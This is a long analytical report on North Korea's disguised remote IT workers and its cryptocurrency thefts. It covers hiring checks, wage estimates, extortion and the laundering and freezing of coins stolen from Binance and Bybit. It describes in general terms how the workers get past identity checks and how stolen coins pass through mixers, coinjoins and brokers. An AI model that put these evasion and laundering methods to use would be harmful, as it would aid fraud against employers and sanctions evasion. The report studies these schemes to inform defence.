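Many employers also leave recruitment to staffing firms, which handled 31 of the 60 jobs that prosecutors list in the Chapman case. One such firm hired "Frank C." in April 2022 and placed him with a Fortune 500 carmaker ten months later. The carmaker could reasonably assume that the firm knew its own employee, and the firm had little reason to doubt him after he had apparently worked for it for ten months. A cybersecurity contractor in California took on nine contract workers linked to the same North Korean group, all through staffing firms.

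The quality of their work also helps these workers stay hired. Sjouwerman points out that they really do their jobs, often at night to match American office hours. A worker using the name "WeiChong C." started at one company in April 2022, earned $234,840 there, and was still owed wages when the authorities stepped in. A manager whose programmer delivers on time has no obvious reason to investigate. Workers who perform poorly are quickly noticed. At the General Services Administration, a US government agency, a contractor called "Dong C." introduced himself at a staff meeting but could say nothing more, then sat silently through several others. The agency decided to dismiss him within five days.

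Companies that find a disguised worker have reasons to keep quiet. The FBI's July alert warns that paying one may break the law in the United States, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, so a company that reports the worker may also be reporting its own offence. It may also have to tell customers who has been reading their data. KnowBe4 published its story, but prosecutors in the Chapman case named none of the employers. No one knows how many companies dismiss such workers without telling anyone.

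When employers stay silent, the worker can use the same identity at the next company or even return to the last one. MSMT reports that some workers, after losing a job, wrote references for their other false identities, hoping the same employer would hire them again.

### Which hiring checks help

Most hiring checks establish whether an identity is real, but not whether it belongs to the applicant. E-Verify, the US government's system for confirming that someone is allowed to work, compares an employee's details with official records. It cannot compare the photograph on a driving licence with the issuing state's copy, so a forged licence with a real person's details can pass. Prosecutors list 107 E-Verify cases in which employers unknowingly submitted false information from workers in the Chapman scheme, but don't say how many the system rejected.

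Fingerprint requirements worked better. In April 2023, a worker using the name "Royd L." got a contract job at the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings. Six days after the agency sent instructions for a fingerprint appointment, the worker reported a death in the family, and then resigned. Another worker, contracted to work for the immigration agency ICE, never submitted fingerprints and did not get clearance, but the staffing firm still paid $24,378 in wages.

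These are only two cases, and the FBI reported in October 2026 that the workers now get around the check by paying Americans to give fingerprints and take drug tests for them. The check may still be worth having, because investigators can identify a facilitator who gives fingerprints.

Official advice has become more demanding. In July 2026 the United States and ten allies, by the law firm Holland & Knight's (2026) count, urged online job platforms to review identity documents strictly and require in-person interviews. They told employers to look for faces that do not match the documents, refusals to appear on video, unusually low rates, and signs that several people share an account. The FBI's October advisory adds live identity checks, passports and E-Verify, which the FBI says can "raise friction" for the workers. The FBI advises against lists of banned names because the name usually belongs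 to a victim of identity theft.

The bureau also says that no single sign is reliable, and that strict controls carry an unusually high risk of flagging honest people. It recommends "identity in depth", in which a company combines many weak signs and keeps checking people after hiring them. To see why this could work, suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 10,000 applicants are disguised workers, and that each check flags 90 per cent of them and 2 per cent of honest applicants.

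| | Disguised workers | Honest applicants | Disguised workers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 | 9,980 | |
| Flagged by one check | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 16 | 4 | 80% |

More than nine in ten of the people flagged by a single check are innocent. When the company uses two checks, most of the people flagged are disguised workers, and it misses only two more of these workers than it would with one. As with Bybit's three signers, this depends on the checks being independent. A facilitator who attends the interview and presents the documents could defeat both checks.

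None of these advisories gives a measured success rate for any check. The best evidence that the checks have some effect is indirect. The FBI says the workers are turning to paid helpers partly because companies have become better at detecting them, and each helper costs money and adds a risk of exposure. I would put most weight on meeting a new employee in person and handing over the laptop there, since "Daniel B." could hardly have come to such a meeting.

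### The spread to Europe

In April 2025, Google reported "an increase of active operations in Europe" (Collier, 2025, *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale*). CSIS dates the shift to the second half of 2024. Mandiant found disguised workers looking for jobs in Germany and Portugal and working on projects in Britain, including websites, blockchain software and an AI application. The workers claimed to be from Italy, Japan, Ukraine and several other countries. In late 2024, one worker was using at least 12 identities across Europe and the United States and applying for jobs in defence and government. The worker used some of these identities as references for the others.

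MSMT suggests that the workers like to use Ukrainian identities because Western companies want to help Ukrainians. European employers may therefore be less suspicious of Ukrainian applicants. Brokers in Ukraine sell a package of verified accounts on job and payment sites for about $120 to $160, and recruit people who urgently need income to lend their names. They have also begun to recruit in Poland because the Ukrainian market is saturated.

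Google thinks American pressure pushed the workers towards Europe. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's Fake IT Worker Scheme Sets Sights on Europe* reports that Google's researchers pointed to criminal charges and to greater awareness among employers, who had made it harder to get and keep American jobs. Lawfare took the shift as a sign that the US authorities were making some difference. It probably is, but the shift doesn't show whether the arrests or the hiring checks mattered more. The workers also didn't abandon the United States. In October 2026 the FBI was still describing dozens of North Korean teams that hired Americans to help them.

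## What do the disguised workers earn, and what access do they gain?

North Korea probably earns several hundred million dollars a year from its disguised workers' wages, although the official estimates are rough. Each job also gives the worker a login to the employer's systems. Some workers have used this access to steal cryptocurrency or to extort employers who dismissed them, but the known thefts have brought in much less than the wages.

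### The official estimates

According to the Justice Department, US agencies warned in May 2022 that a North Korean IT worker could earn up to $300,000 a year, and that together the workers earned hundreds of millions. In March 2024, shortly before its mandate ended, the UN panel of experts put the total at $250 million to $600 million a year. MSMT gave a higher range for 2024, $350 million to $800 million, and thought the workers had earned slightly more in 2023. In October 2026 the US Treasury still put the total at hundreds of millions, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker* (2026).

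MSMT cites only information from its member states for its range and doesn't explain the calculation. But it also estimates how many IT workers there were in early 2025, and reports that those abroad earned an average of $10,000 a month. It thinks those inside North Korea may earn about the same. These figures allow a rough check:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| IT workers abroad | 1,000 | 2,000 |
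| IT workers inside North Korea | 450 | 1,200 |
| Yearly earnings of both groups at $10,000 a month each | $174 million | $384 million |
| MSMT's estimate of yearly revenue | $350 million | $800 million |

The two ranges barely overlap. For 3,200 workers to bring in $800 million, they would have to earn an average of $250,000 each.

MSMT calls its headcount conservative, so there may be more workers than it counted. In 2023 the UN panel thought that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. One of the monitoring states estimated that North Korea had about 4,000 IT workers in 2021, including those at home. At $10,000 a month each, they would have earned $480 million a year.

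MSMT's later report on overseas labour gives another reason to doubt the top of its range for IT workers. Its upper estimate is also $800 million, but that covers labourers of every kind in 2025. The 15,000 to 30,000 labourers in Russia earned an average of $7,500 each, or $113 million to $225 million in total, which leaves well under $800 million for everyone else, including the IT workers. The comparison isn't exact, because the later report leaves out IT workers inside North Korea and covers a different year. Still, the lower half of MSMT's range for IT workers seems more likely than the upper half.

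Even so, a worker who brings in $10,000 a month earns as much as 16 average labourers in Russia.

### Quotas and shares

Each team has a manager who gets identity documents and payment accounts for the workers and makes sure they meet their quotas. MSMT reports that the usual quota is at least $10,000 a month per worker, but one manager in Russia set targets ranging from $3,500 to $100,000. 38 North infers from MSMT's evidence that workers typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month, which would put many of them below the usual quota.

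IT workers who hide that they are North Korean can earn far more than those hired openly. In early 2025, a company in Vladivostok that knew it was hiring North Koreans had a ten-year contract for 25 IT workers, who would get an average salary of at least $1,200 a month plus $4 an hour for overtime. A disguised worker who earns $10,000 a month from Western employers makes about eight times that salary.

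Workers keep little of what they earn. They normally have to give half their income to the organisation that sent them. The government often takes at least another 5 to 10 per cent, and superiors and foreign partners also expect a share. Some workers keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent, or $500 to $1,000 in a month when they earn $10,000. Facilitators' shares range from about 1 per cent of revenue in the Chapman case to about 10 per cent in the Japanese one.

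Some workers have to use their own money to pay what they owe to others. MSMT found the same among overseas labourers in general, some of whom end up in debt to the state because it takes more than they earn. The labourers work long hours, and the authorities tightly control where they go and whom they talk to. The Ministry of State Security watches some IT teams to prevent defections. One team of 15 in China lived in a clothing factory's dormitory.

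A leak from a North Korean payment server shows where some of the money went. The security firm DTEX found that $1.97 million passed through Korea Ryonbong General Corporation, a defence company under sanctions, between December 2025 and February 2026, according to SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026). That is a rate of about $8 million a year through one company. DTEX also says the money pays for domestic programmes and helps supply arms to Russia's military. Payment records are better evidence than an unexplained range, but these cover only a small part of the scheme.

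### The raids and charges of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced two sets of actions against the scheme. In Texas, FBI agents had taken 187 devices from more than 40 homes in raids from 21 to 25 September. In Ohio, prosecutors had charged 14 people in connection with a group that held jobs at more than 70 American companies and collected about $3 million in pay.

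Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, describes the Ohio indictment. Two of the 14 defendants are Americans, and both have been arrested. One allegedly lent his name and a fraudulent driving licence to help a worker get a job. The other allegedly hosted laptops at his home and received about $190,000 from five employers. Ten other defendants are in China. Prosecutors say an uncharged Ohio resident kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. The group also allegedly filed false employment records in the names of more than 25 identity theft victims.

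The $3 million comes from the Ohio indictment. It isn't clear whether that case is connected to the Texas homes, and the department did not answer when Greig asked. Nobody has published what the Texas laptop farms earned. According to North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026), an FBI official said that each seized laptop might represent one deceived company. If all 187 devices did, and each company paid as much as the average company in the Ohio case, the total would be about $8 million. The number of companies is probably lower, because some of the devices were switching equipment rather than laptops.

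### The sanctions on Russian launderers

Two weeks later, on 28 October, the United States sanctioned one organisation and ten people. The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (2026) identifies the ten as eight North Koreans and two Russians, Vitold Obertas and Ilya Boykov.

The Treasury accuses two Russians, Obertas and Boykov, of converting money for Amnokgang, a North Korean company that runs IT workers. Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that each allegedly converted about $3.5 million, Obertas since January 2025 and Boykov since 2024. For Obertas, Newsroom America instead reports nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency and at least $1.25 million in other currencies.

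Some of this money may not be wages. MSMT examined more than $2 million that Amnokgang had converted through a partner in Vietnam and found that Amnokgang's IT workers had directly earned only about 15 per cent of it. Counting all the money that launderers handle as wages would therefore overstate the workers' income.

The sanctioned organisation, the First Financial and Technical Development Center, allegedly managed millions of dollars that North Koreans in Russia had earned. Greig reports that six of its workers made at least $750,000 between them from the start of 2025, or $125,000 each on average. Over the 22 months to the announcement, that is about $5,700 a month each. The workers may have earned more, but this minimum fits 38 North's range better than a $10,000 average does.

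### What researchers expect

CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the raids, thinks they are unlikely to have a lasting effect and expects the damage to be limited mostly to the area where the laptops were. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* also reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived. But Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations, told Otto that each seized laptop and exposed facilitator raises North Korea's costs.

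In June 2025 US authorities acted against the scheme across 16 states and seized about 200 computers and 29 financial accounts, according to the Justice Department. Fifteen months later, agents found almost as many devices in Texas alone. American police can't reach the workers, so a raid removes only their equipment and helpers. The workers can lose some jobs as a result, as they did when the Ukrainian facilitator Didenko was arrested, but they can recruit another American and apply again.

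Sanctions work even more slowly. They can discourage banks and exchanges from dealing with Boykov and Obertas, but they don't stop either man from doing business in Russia.

### How wages compare with theft

In the Ohio case, $3 million from 70 companies works out at about $43,000 per company. The Chapman scheme brought in about $55,000 per company, so the Ohio figure does not look unusual. At the Ohio rate, this is how many jobs the workers would need to match other sums:

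| Sum to match | Amount | Jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A year of IT workers' wages, as MSMT estimates them | $350 million to $800 million | About 8,000 to 19,000 |
| The Bybit theft | $1.5 billion | About 35,000 |
| The Binance theft | $6.34 billion | About 148,000 |

Even if North Korea has 3,200 IT workers, each would have to get about 11 jobs to match the Bybit theft. To earn what MSMT estimates, each would need three to six jobs a year, which is possible because many workers hold several at once. MSMT describes workers at one North Korean company who held jobs at more than eight foreign firms under at least two false names. But the table may overstate the number of jobs needed, since prosecutors count only the pay they can trace.

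The thefts look less dominant over a longer period because the workers earn wages every year. By MSMT's estimate, those wages would add up to the amount stolen from Bybit in two to four years. In 2024, the workers earned about 30 to 70 per cent as much as the $1.19 billion that MSMT says hackers stole. These are all gross amounts, and earning the wages takes many more people than carrying out one large theft.

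### Data and extortion

Employers give disguised workers access that a hacker would have to steal. A programmer usually needs to read and change the company's source code, and may also need its customer records.

Some workers copy this material and use it to extort the employer when they lose the job. MSMT reports Mandiant's assessment that extortion attempts have increased since late October 2024 and that the workers have begun to target larger organisations. Recently dismissed workers threatened to publish their former employers' data, including source code for internal projects, or give it to a competitor.

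MSMT suggests that these workers suspect the employer has discovered who they are, so they no longer hope to be rehired under another name. Workers who still have their jobs have good reason not to threaten anyone, because a threat would end their wages.

Greig reports that by October 2026, according to the FBI, some workers had escalated to threatening violence to get money and paying facilitators to visit companies in person and intimidate them. Some of these visits came after a company removed a worker's accounts, so a company that dismisses a disguised worker thousands of miles away may still face intimidation in person.

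MSMT does not say how much companies have paid in total or how many have received such threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the workers extort "substantial payments" but gave no figure.

Workers can also sell data without threatening anyone. The team in the factory dormitory built gambling websites for clients, charging about $5,000 for a site and $2,000 to $5,000 a month to maintain it. Team members used their access to copy customers' account information and sold personal data to others.

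### Thefts by insiders

MSMT lists four cryptocurrency thefts in 2024 that a private firm attributes to IT workers:

| Target | Amount taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Munchables, a blockchain game | $62.5 million | Returned the next day |
| OnyxDAO | $3.8 million | No return reported |
| Exclusible Penthouse | $827,000 | No return reported |
| BTCTurk, an exchange | Not given | No return reported |

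A developer working for the game Munchables stole coins from it. The coins were on a small network called Blast, and the fast services for moving coins off it accepted only tiny amounts at a time. Blast's own service had no such limit but took 14 days. The thief cashed out just $6,220, then returned the rest after talking to Blast's creator.

Apart from Munchables, the known insider thefts were a minor source of income, unless the sum taken from BTCTurk was large. Those with published amounts total about $4.6 million, around 1 per cent of what MSMT estimates the workers earned that year.

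Workers in North Korea used false identities to get jobs at a blockchain company in Atlanta and stole cryptocurrency from it, according to Fox News.

### Defence and government work

Access to a defence contractor is harder to value than wages or stolen cryptocurrency, but it may matter more to a state that builds missiles. Besides the worker with 12 identities who sought defence jobs in Europe, Mandiant found two suspected workers applying for American jobs in spring 2024. One job required a security clearance, and the other was at a government contractor.

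A senior FBI official said in June 2025 that the fake IT worker scheme had affected at least one US government contractor, according to Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025). The workers now look for identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a security clearance, and they try to get serving soldiers to host laptops for them. A court has convicted at least one American soldier who let workers use his identity.

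It is harder to show that secrets have reached North Korea this way. The closest example in MSMT's 2025 report is Ryugyong Technology Company, which belongs to the Munitions Industry Department. Its employees had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and tried to buy drone parts, while its IT workers held jobs in the United States, Canada and several other countries. MSMT doesn't say that the diagrams came from one of these workers' employers, but the example does show that one organisation can both run disguised workers and seek parts for weapons.

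In late 2023, some of the workers also fraudulently got work with a regional hospital network in China, North Korea's main ally. MSMT thinks this put patients' data at risk, but reports no theft.

### How often does a job lead to something worse?

Nobody can calculate properly how often disguised workers steal, because employers often keep quiet about them and may never learn what one copied. For cryptocurrency, dividing MSMT's headcount of 1,450 to 3,200 workers by the four known cases in 2024 gives one known theft a year for every 360 to 800 workers. The true rate must be higher if some thefts were never traced to an employee, but it would have to be many times higher for stealing to be normal among these workers.

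Copying data is probably much more common, since programmers download code as part of the job and an extra copy may go unnoticed. When prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans in an earlier case, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the North Korean government directs its workers to steal sensitive information, according to the Justice Department. Most known extortion attempts followed a dismissal, which suggests that many workers keep copied data in reserve.

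None of the largest thefts is known to have begun with a disguised worker. Hackers got into Sky Mavis, Safe, Binance and Drift by deceiving people who already worked there. A new remote employee seldom has authority over a large wallet and would first have to earn the trust that existing staff already had.

A worker who can't steal or launder coins alone could pass access to a hacking team. MSMT says workers and hackers increasingly collaborate. It found that workers at an animation studio in Dalian, China, had been in contact with known hackers and used many of the same facilitators. 38 North objects that MSMT doesn't explain whether such cooperation is organised or occasional. If it became routine, a job that now brings in $43,000 could be worth far more to North Korea for the access it gives to the employer's systems.

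## How much of the stolen money can North Korea spend?

By early December 2026, companies and governments had frozen about $2.9 billion of the $6.34 billion that hackers took from Binance. That left roughly $3.4 billion, most of it in coins that have no issuer to freeze them. North Korea will end up with less than that because it has to pay others to turn the coins into cash, and their share isn't well documented.

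### How stolen coins become cash

Issuers can freeze some kinds of stolen cryptocurrency, and investigators can follow most coins on public ledgers. MSMT reports that North Korean hackers usually begin by swapping what they have stolen for coins without an issuer, mainly ether and bitcoin. They spread these over many wallets and sometimes put them through a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins so that outsiders can't easily tell whose coins went where. Then they may keep the coins in offline wallets and wait.

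When the thieves are ready to sell, they usually change the coins into USDT, a dollar stablecoin, and send it to a broker. Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze it, so the thieves briefly risk losing the money again. The broker keeps a cut and pays the rest in ordinary money, often into Chinese bank accounts that North Koreans control under Chinese citizens' names. The ledger records the transfer of coins to the broker but not the broker's payment.

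This is why tracing firms can often say where stolen coins went but not who finally got paid. *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (NK PRO, 2026) quotes a similar comment, that the proceeds can pass through organised crime groups, go-betweens and cash, where a ledger can't be used to trace them.

### Chinese brokers and Huione

Most of the known brokers are in China. Two of them, Wu Huihui and Cheng Hung Man, have been under US sanctions since 2023. According to MSMT, Wu helped a North Korean hacker sell more than $2.6 million in bitcoin, and in 2019 he exchanged millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency for yuan, which he paid into accounts that North Korea controlled. Cheng, a trader in Hong Kong, used front companies to pay other firms in exchange for cryptocurrency. With that kind of help, North Korea can pay a foreign supplier without handling cash,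 and the supplier sees an ordinary payment from a company.

The monitors found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks, including the country's biggest, to launder stolen coins or IT workers' wages. The banks may not have known whose money it was. Some of the monitoring states say they have repeatedly given China the names, photographs and account numbers of brokers since 2023, and that China did not indicate that it had taken any action.

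Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, offered a similar service. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit found that North Korean hackers had laundered at least $37.6 million from the DMM Bitcoin theft and three thefts in 2023 through the group's payments business, Huione Pay. A North Korean with close ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau regularly met a Huione Pay official in person, and officials there knew of the North Korean connection. Cambodia's central bank declined to renew Huione Pay's licence, but the company kept operating. In October 2025 the United States cut Huione off from the US financial system.

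The $37.6 million is a minimum, but it is about an eighth of what DMM Bitcoin alone lost. Huione seems to have been one of many outlets, so closing it would make laundering less convenient but would not stop it.

### What happened to the coins from Binance

The FBI saw the hackers convert what they took from Binance mainly into ether. In the first few days, the launderers used about 12,000 wallets on 11 networks and made about 40,000 transactions, according to figures from the tracing firm Elliptic reported by Greig. They moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, going through 12,000 wallets takes about three and a half days, roughly the time that had passed since the theft, so the laundering must have run day and night.

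Elliptic warned exchanges that a wallet that passes a check could receive stolen coins a few hours later. Some services that swap coins said they couldn't block transactions because they are decentralised.

Using more wallets slows investigators down, but each transfer still leaves a public record. Swaps between networks are harder to follow because the two ledgers contain no explicit link. *LOCARD* (Yu and Knottenbelt, 2026) describes how analysts can infer one. If bitcoin worth $600,000 arrives in a wallet, they search the other network for a deposit made shortly before and worth slightly more, since the swap service takes a fee. On a busy network, several deposits may fit. But if many such arrivals lead back to the same earlier wallet, one person or group probably controls all of these wallets. Yu and Knottenbelt automated this search and tested it successfully on parts of the Bybit laundering.

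The launderers were slower to move most of the money. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that by 7 November they had converted about $175 million of the stolen assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin. They had not yet moved the bitcoin taken directly from Binance or most of the ether.

Two weeks later the hackers were moving the money much faster. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that they had put $149 million through "coinjoins", transactions in which several people combine their payments so that outsiders can't easily match senders to recipients. They did about 90 per cent of this in four days, and also moved 488,000 ether. 채's *바이낸스 해킹 연계 지갑, 나흘간 이더 약 48만 개 이동…일부는 비트코인으로 교환* (2026) reports that they moved ether worth about $594 million to new wallets in two days. By late November they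 had reportedly sent a total of $247 million through bitcoin mixing, or about 4 per cent of the theft.

### Frozen, seized and returned

Officials and companies have announced several large sums since the theft, and most of them overlap. An issuer or exchange can freeze coins by blocking transfers. A court can then restrain the same coins or let the government seize them, and prosecutors can sue for forfeiture, which makes the government their legal owner. Even then, the victim may have received nothing. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that one balance can go through all these stages and appear in each announcement.

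| Announced in 2026 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Nearly $2.7 billion | Coins frozen after the theft |
| 3 November | $2.85 billion | Coins frozen or intercepted by Binance and others; a later count that largely repeats the first |
| 12 November | More than $1.2 billion | Coins a US court allowed the government to seize or restrain; part of the frozen total |
| 23 November | More than $1.1 billion | Coins named in a US forfeiture suit; already under restraint |
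| 23 November | More than $2.9 billion | Everything frozen, seized or returned with US help |
| 2 December | $28 million | Frozen coins sent back to Binance |

The first figure comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. Stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum Security Council did most of the freezing. The council is a committee with emergency powers over a network built on Ethereum. The Secret Service says its investigators began identifying and freezing coins within minutes.

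The cryptocurrency seized in November was part of the $2.7 billion, according to Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026), which explains that a court had authorised the government to seize or restrain it. News reports made the seizure sound like new money. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) carried the FBI's statement that it had seized the coins. The forfeiture suit covers "these same assets", according to an official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The best current total is therefore $2.9 billion, and the smaller sums should not be added to it.

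The suit is for $1.15 billion in the stablecoin USDC, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance Hack* (2026). Bureaucracy Times puts it at $1.17 billion and reports an unusual arrangement in which Circle, which issues USDC, will create replacement tokens if prosecutors win. Nobody would then have to get the old ones out of the hackers' wallets.

Binance has recovered very little so far. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes a recovery of $28 million as the first, but 채 had reported eleven days earlier that $32 million had already been recovered. Even if these are separate payments, they total less than 1 per cent of the amount stolen. The $28 million was in USD1, a stablecoin linked to a company backed by President Trump's family. USD1's issuer, BitGo, could move the frozen tokens without the holder's consent. A court in Abu Dhabi has also granted Binance a freezing order.

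North Korea can't spend a coin that stays frozen, whether or not Binance ever gets it back. The $2.9 billion is therefore the figure to subtract when working out how much North Korea can spend.

Less is known about the rest of the money. TRM Labs said at the end of October that the attacker still held $2.4 billion in assets with no issuer. Three weeks later, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported a similar figure, $2.35 billion, in wallets linked to the attack. That amount and the frozen coins total about $5.2 billion, leaving some $1.1 billion of the theft in neither group. The launderers have presumably moved much of it through swaps and mixers, and may have sold some. According to Greig, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, wrote on LinkedIn that about half the stolen money had apparently moved so often that recovering more would be "incredibly difficult".

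### Bybit's coins seven months later

Circle and other issuers froze many of the coins stolen from Binance, but the crypto stolen from Bybit was mostly ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. The large freeze in 2026 owes a lot to investigators' quick work, but also to the large share of Binance's holdings that was in stablecoins.

MSMT reports that North Korea had "likely" cashed out all of the Bybit money by September 2025, seven months after the theft. It bases this on information from a participating state and publishes no calculation. It also reports that a broker in Hong Kong had helped to cash out more than $100 million by April 2025, and that one in Russia handled at least $60 million, some of it from Bybit. Even if all of that money came from Bybit, the two brokers would account for only about 11 per cent of the theft.

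A US judge has since frozen some of the stolen assets on Bybit's behalf, which seems to contradict the claim that North Korea had cashed out everything. Both could be true if North Korea had already sold the coins that the court froze. Otherwise the claim is exaggerated, though perhaps only slightly.

If North Korea sold $1.46 billion in seven months, it averaged about $210 million a month. At that pace, selling the $3.4 billion left after the Binance freezes would take more than 16 months, until about March 2028. The launderers may have become faster since, and MSMT says the size of the Bybit theft had already forced North Korea to use more brokers. But brokers need a matching amount of ordinary money for every sale, which automation doesn't supply.

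### Who bears the loss when coins are frozen

Michael Barnhart, a researcher at DTEX, thinks TraderTraitor hands its stolen coins to Chinese launderers almost at once. He told Greig that the launderers pay a lump sum or a percentage for them, after which "the risk of freezes or tracking falls entirely on the Chinese criminal syndicates". He says other North Korean teams, such as CryptoCore, hand over their coins more slowly.

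If he is right, a freeze that comes after the sale doesn't reduce what North Korea earned from that theft, but it should lower the price launderers will pay for coins from the next one. In an invented example, a launderer who expects to lose 20 per cent of the coins to freezes and wants another 10 per cent for costs and profit can pay up to 70 cents on the dollar. After a theft like Binance, in which about 46 per cent of the coins were frozen, the same launderer would offer about 44 cents next time.

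Launderers are less likely to have paid for the coins frozen at Binance. Issuers had frozen nearly $2.7 billion by the day after the theft, and nobody would knowingly buy a frozen token. North Korea probably bore most of that loss unless the two sides had agreed a price in advance. North Korea also bears some of the risk if the deal is for a percentage of what the launderers manage to cash out.

MSMT's account is more mixed than Barnhart's. It finds that the hackers often launder coins themselves, but that they probably outsourced some of the Bybit laundering to Chinese intermediaries. Public ledgers don't show who owns the coins, because a transfer looks the same whoever holds the key. The $2.35 billion still in wallets linked to the Binance attack could belong to hackers who are waiting to move it or to launderers who have already paid for it.

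The size of the discount affects North Korea's income more than the remaining uncertainty about the freezes does. Barnhart gives no rate. MSMT says brokers take a cut and that fees, costs, price changes and police action can cause further losses, but it doesn't quantify them. The table shows North Korea's income at different discount rates, assuming nobody freezes any more of the Binance coins and North Korea sold everything it took from Bybit.

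| Share lost to launderers and brokers | Net from Binance | Net from Bybit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 30% | $2.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion |

Even if launderers and brokers took half of the proceeds from Binance, what remained would exceed the full amount the hackers stole from Bybit. A fall in cryptocurrency prices could change this. Elliptic's figures imply that a bitcoin was worth about $76,000 when the launderers converted the first coins and $64,500 when they mixed them, a fall of 15 per cent. Anyone who waits for investigators to lose interest also risks such a fall.

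### What the money buys

Brett Leatherman of the FBI said North Korea's government "relies on proceeds from large-scale cryptocurrency theft" to fund its weapons programme, according to Greig. The best public evidence for this comes from individual deals.

MSMT lists several in which North Korean officials used USDT or meant to:

| Date | Goods | North Korea's role | Value and status |
|---|---|---|---|
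| 2024 | Several tons of gold | Seller | About $300 million; sought a buyer |
| 2024 | Russian fuel | Buyer | Value not given; attempted to pay |
| Late 2024 | Portable anti-aircraft missiles for a buyer in Sudan | Seller | More than $10 million; had a contract |
| January 2025 | Military communications equipment for a customer in Laos | Seller | Value not given; customer paid partly in USDT |
| 2025 | An armoured vehicle | Buyer | Nearly $1 million; intended to buy |

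These deals are limited evidence about stolen money because North Korea was the seller in three of the five, so the cryptocurrency would have come from a customer. MSMT describes only the Laos sale as completed. The deals do show that North Korea's arms dealers accept stablecoins and that its buyers want to pay with them, so North Korea may be able to spend some stolen money without converting it to cash. Paying in USDT is easier and safer than carrying banknotes across a border, though Tether can freeze it.

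The Ronin theft of 2022 provides a more direct link. A representative in Cambodia of Saeng Pil Trading Company, an arms dealer that belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, controlled accounts that held part of the proceeds. This doesn't show what the company bought with the money.

There is strong evidence that North Korea's weapons organisations receive stolen money, but much weaker evidence that a particular theft paid for a particular missile. The thefts would help the weapons programme even if none of the stolen money were spent on weapons, because using it to buy fuel, for example, would free other money for missile parts.

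## How much has been taken in total, and how reliable are the figures?

By the end of October 2026, North Korean hackers had stolen roughly $13 billion to $14 billion in cryptocurrency, about half of it from Binance. These figures are for the total stolen, so North Korea has kept less. The tracing firm TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion in 100 thefts since 2017. *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a competing firm, counts $13.24 billion since 2021.

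The table compares the two firms' yearly figures with those of the official sanctions monitors (the UN panel of experts until 2023 and MSMT after that). All amounts are in millions of dollars. An "implied" figure is a firm's total minus its figures for the other years.

| Year | TRM Labs | Chainalysis | Sanctions monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100 | 29 | 89 |
| 2018 | 400 | 522 | 448 |
| 2019 | 200 | 271 | 209 |
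| 2020 | 290 | 301 | 300 |
| 2021 | 250 | 506 | 176 |
| 2022 | 850 | 1,100 | 992 |
| 2023 | 600 | 660 | 753 |
| 2024 | About 800 | 1,340 | 1,192 |
| 2025 | About 1,900 (implied) | 2,020 | 1,646 (to September) |
| 2026, to late October | 7,400 | About 7,600 (implied) | No figure yet |
| Total | 12,800 | About 14,400 | 5,805 (to September 2025) |

品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026) notes that news reports did not say whether Chainalysis had included the Binance theft, which happened on the last day its figures cover. Chainalysis must have included it, because the other known thefts of 2026 total far less than $7.6 billion.

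TRM's headline total covers four more years than Chainalysis', so the gap between them is larger than it looks. Since 2021, TRM has counted about $11.8 billion, and Chainalysis' total for the same period is about 12 per cent higher. Press reports often get the starting date wrong. The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* gives Chainalysis' earlier total of $6.75 billion as the amount stolen since 2022, while DL News dates a nearly identical total from 2016. The yearly figures for 2022 to 2025 add up to $5.1 billion, so only the 2016 date fits.

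### What a stolen coin was worth

The monitors value stolen coins at their price at the time of the theft, which is reasonable because outsiders seldom know what the hackers got for them. But prices can move quickly, which is the main reason estimates of the Ronin theft differ by $85 million.

Stolen tokens are hardest to value when few people trade them. In February 2024, hackers attacked PlayDapp, a blockchain gaming company. MSMT counts the theft as $290 million, but Taylor Monahan, a researcher who keeps her own list of North Korean thefts, counts $36 million. The figures probably differ because the hackers created an enormous number of new PlayDapp tokens for themselves. Trying to sell that many would collapse the market price, which is based on trades of far fewer tokens.

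Using Monahan's figure for PlayDapp would lower MSMT's 2024 total from $1.19 billion to about $940 million. More than a fifth of the official total therefore depends on which price is used for one obscure token.

### Which thefts to count

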